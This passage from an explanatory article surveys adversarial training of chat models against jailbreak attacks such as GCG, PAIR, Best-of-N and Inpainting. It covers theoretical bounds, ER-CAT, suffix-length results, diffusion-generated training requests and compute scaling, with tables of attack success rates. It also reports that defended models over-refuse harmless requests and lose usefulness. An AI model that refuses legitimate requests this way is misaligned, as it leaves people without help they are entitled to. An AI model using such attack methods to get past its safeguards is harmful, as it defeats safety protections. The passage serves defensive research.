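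They analyse a linear transformer, a simplified model with one attention layer and no nonlinear step. Its prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a regression problem, each consisting of an input and its label, followed by a new input whose label the model has to predict. An embedding matrix $W$ turns each input into a vector. Training shifts each example's vector by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, the attacker instead shifts the last $M$ inputs themselves, by up to $\rho$ each. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under attack, $R$, satisfies

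$$R\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much $W$ stretches inputs in each of $d$ perpendicular directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The $O$ notation omits constant factors. Since $\varepsilon$ appears only in the denominator, a larger radius lowers the bound for a given $W$. With one direction and $\sigma=1$, the ratio $\sigma^4/(\sigma^4+\varepsilon^4)$ falls from 0.94 at $\varepsilon=0.5$ to 0.5 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.06 at $\varepsilon=2$.

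But training also changes $W$. If doubling the radius led the model to learn an embedding matrix twice as large, the numerator and denominator would both grow 16-fold and the bound would stay the same. Miyato and colleagues rescaled their embeddings to prevent this.

The bound also doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses as it becomes more robust. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model's prediction, $\varepsilon^2$ appears inside a matrix inverse, so with $W$ fixed, the prediction shrinks towards zero as the radius grows, whatever examples the prompt contains. An attack can't change the output of a model that always predicts zero, but such a model is useless, and its error is included in the bound's $O(1)$ term.

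The proof covers only linear transformers that solve linear regression, and it assumes training on an upper bound of the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. Its attacker moves existing inputs by a limited distance instead of choosing tokens from a vocabulary. The theory gives a reason why protection might carry over from embeddings to inputs, but we can't use it to determine what perturbation radius a real chatbot needs.

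The bound is lowest when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, therefore adds a penalty to CAT's loss, $\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the mean singular value and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. They tested it on six models with 100 harmful requests and six attacks, including GCG and PAIR. The table shows the average success rate across the six attacks. The win rate measures usefulness, based on how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answers to those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. All figures are percentages.

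| Model | Attack success, untrained | Attack success, CAT | Attack success, ER-CAT | Win rate, untrained | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
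| Gemma 2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

ER-CAT didn't beat CAT on both robustness and usefulness for any model. Vicuna and Mistral were slightly less robust but much more useful with ER-CAT than with CAT. The reverse was true for Llama 2 and Qwen. Llama 3.1 and Gemma were slightly less robust and also less useful with ER-CAT, and Llama 3.1's usefulness was 16 points lower.

Even the gains may not come from the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight alone would tend to preserve usefulness, and they report no CAT run with a weight of 0.1. The results were also unstable. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded 12.0% of the time with $\beta=0.4$ and 30.0% with $\beta=0.6$. This 18-point difference is larger than any between CAT and ER-CAT on a single attack in the main comparison.

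### Are there too many texts to cover?

The limits set by Li and colleagues allow an attacker to change 13 words of a 44-word news story, with 50 candidates for each. Counting every choice of positions, the number of versions is

$$\binom{44}{13}\times 50^{13}\;\approx\;(5.2\times10^{10})\times(1.2\times10^{22})\;\approx\;6\times10^{32}.$$

This count ignores any limit on similarity, which would exclude most of the possibilities. Even with a single valid substitute per word, there would still be about 50 billion ways to change 13 words. For a 208-word film review with 20 words changed, the count without a similarity limit is above $10^{61}$. Li and colleagues suggest that this larger search space explains why models are less robust on film reviews than on news.

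No defender can train on all these versions. Attacks also succeed easily because the attacker follows the model's scores from word to word and never needs to explore most of the space. TextFooler used an average of only 317 queries per news story against undefended BERT, and FreeLB++ raised that to 419. PGD follows gradients in the same way, finding damaging shifts within a few steps although a ball contains infinitely many points.

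Results on suffixes, the strings that GCG and similar attacks add after a request, are also evidence against the number of possible texts being the main cause of the gaps. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained five chat models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens and $10^{541}$ of 120. Yet training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% at every length tested, up to 120 tokens.

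Fu and colleagues explain this with an earlier version of the linear-transformer analysis. The part of their error bound that depends on length is proportional to

$$N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4},$$

where $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of altered examples in training and in the attack. Doubling the training length therefore offsets an attack four times as long. In the real models, GCG's success rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, with a correlation above 0.7 in all five. This fits the theory but doesn't single out the square root, since almost any measure that rises with the attack length and falls with the training length would correlate with success.

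In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in GPT-2-style transformers trained on regression problems. Models trained against attacks that changed a few examples were also protected against attacks that changed more examples. They also proved that an attacker can force an ordinarily trained linear transformer to make any prediction by replacing one example, if the replacement can differ from the original by any amount. So in these simple models, the size of a change can matter more than the number of examples changed.

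Training on longer suffixes didn't keep improving protection against PAIR's rewordings. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes but was 55% after training on 50-token ones. On Qwen, it fell from 71% to 25% with 20 tokens and was 26% with 50. PAIR's remaining successes therefore depended more on the kind of training text than on its length. Longer suffixes also increased training time, from 13.8 hours to 20.4 on Vicuna.

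### What the training requests leave out

A model may refuse a request followed by an optimised string but answer the same request in the past tense or in a less common language. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to the training set. Adversarial training should protect against all the requests that people might write, but it uses a small, fixed set of them. The search for perturbations covers inputs close to the requests in that set, and a past-tense version may not be close to any of them.

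One proposed remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), produces more varied requests by working backwards from the answer. It uses a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words anywhere in a text and can therefore write a request to fit a given answer. An ordinary generative model writes text from left to right, so it can only continue a request.

1. For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, fix the harmful answer and have the diffusion model write 1,000 requests that could have led to it.
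2. Keep the 16 requests that work best against the model to be defended, which gives 1,600 in total.
3. Train on these with CAT, adding a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to those it made before training.

Hu and colleagues tested the result on 100 harmful behaviours from another benchmark. The Best-of-N attack tries many random scramblings of a request, and Inpainting uses requests written by a diffusion model. "Any attack" is the share of behaviours for which at least one of five attacks succeeded. The table omits the fifth attack, which repeats the plain request 1,000 times. "Diffusion only" means training on the new requests without shifting their embeddings. MixAT is the version that also trains on GCG strings. All figures are percentages.

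| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Diffusion only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
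| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

On Llama 3, shifting embeddings without adding the new requests stopped Best-of-N but not Inpainting, while adding the new requests without shifting embeddings stopped Inpainting but not Best-of-N. Gaps in the training set and weaknesses close to each training request therefore seem to be separate problems. The CAT result is also relevant to the mismatch argument. Hu and colleagues ran CAT with practically no radius limit, so only the number and size of the search steps limited the shift, and Inpainting still succeeded on 88% of behaviours.

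DAT's advantage over MixAT comes almost entirely from Inpainting, the attack that most resembles DAT's training data. On Llama 3, each of the other attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time against MixAT and at most 8% against DAT. None of the five attacks translates requests or changes their tense, although models' failures on such rewordings motivated DAT. The results show that training on diffusion-written requests protects well against other diffusion-written requests, but they don't show how much it helps against other kinds of rewording.

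The choice of requests mattered more than their number. Hu and colleagues found that training on one effective request per behaviour stopped Inpainting on 46% of behaviours, and training on 16 effective ones stopped it on 78%. Training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 requests stopped it on only 39%.

They also prove that the average worst-case loss on the diffusion model's requests differs from the loss on real ones by at most $2B\eta$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of the loss and $\eta$ is the average distance between the two distributions of requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is useful only if $\eta$ is small, which would be very hard to check for real language. It also doesn't cover the requests used in training, because keeping the best 16 of 1,000 changes their distribution.

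At least one attack still succeeded against DAT on 36% of behaviours with Llama 3 and 18% with Qwen. This is a demanding test, since Inpainting alone tries up to 1,024 requests and Best-of-N another 1,000. An attacker who tried only a few requests would succeed less often.

### How much usefulness does robustness cost?

Some gaps may remain because closing them would make models refuse too much. In Fu and Wang's tests, CAT lowered every model's win rate, by 14 points on Qwen to 75 on Mistral. In Hu and colleagues' tests, DAT lowered the XSTest score by 20 points on Llama 3 and 28 on Qwen. (These scores aren't comparable with those in *MixAT*, where the undefended Llama 3 answered 98% of harmless requests.) Accuracy on MMLU barely changed. The models mostly kept their knowledge but either refused more often or gave less useful answers, which fits the earlier finding that some of them refuse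 requests because of the requests' style.

Adversarial training has harmed classifiers' performance on ordinary inputs much less than chatbots'. FreeLB++ slightly raised BERT's accuracy on unaltered text, and Howe and colleagues found that accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed level or improved during adversarial training. One likely reason is that a classifier learns to give an altered text the same label as before, so training on altered text reinforces what it learns from unaltered text. A chatbot learns to refuse the altered requests, and it can start refusing harmless requests that look similar.

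The amount of helpfulness lost to adversarial training varies too much between models to follow a fixed law. On Qwen, CAT cut average attack success from 54% to 12.5% and lowered win rate by 14 points. On Vicuna, CAT lowered win rate by 40 points, but the settings used for ER-CAT recovered 28 of them and raised attack success by only three points. Better settings don't remove the trade-off, however. When Hu and colleagues tuned DAT to answer nearly as many harmless requests as the original Llama 3, they found it about as robust to Inpainting as earlier methods. Those methods had resisted Inpainting on only 6% to 23% of behaviours in the main comparison, so DAT had probably lost most of its advantage.

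### Will larger models and more training close the gap?

Size alone doesn't make a model robust. Howe and colleagues first tested classifiers built from the Pythia models without adversarial training. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model (7.6 million parameters) and less than 20% of the time against the largest (about 12 billion). But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on a task that compares the lengths of two words. Results with the newer Qwen2.5 models were also mixed.

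Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total because each round took longer. On spam detection, adversarial training that used only 0.001% of the model's pre-training computation cut an attack's success rate from about half to less than 10%. The attack used 0.0001% of the pre-training computation on each text, a tenth of what the adversarial training used in total.

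To maintain the same robustness, a defender must increase computation faster than an attacker does. Let $D$ be the computation used for adversarial training and $A$ the computation an attacker needs per text to succeed 2% of the time. Howe and colleagues found that $A$ grows roughly as $D^{s}$, with $s$ below 1 at every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, 16 times as much adversarial training would only quadruple the computation the attacker needs. The exponent was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

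For the same $D$, however, larger models took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more computation than defending it. The trend comes from spam classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, so extending it to today's chatbots is speculative. Their defence also relied on GCG. Searching over embeddings or hidden layers takes less computation and could help the defender, but only if the protection carries over to attacks made of real text.
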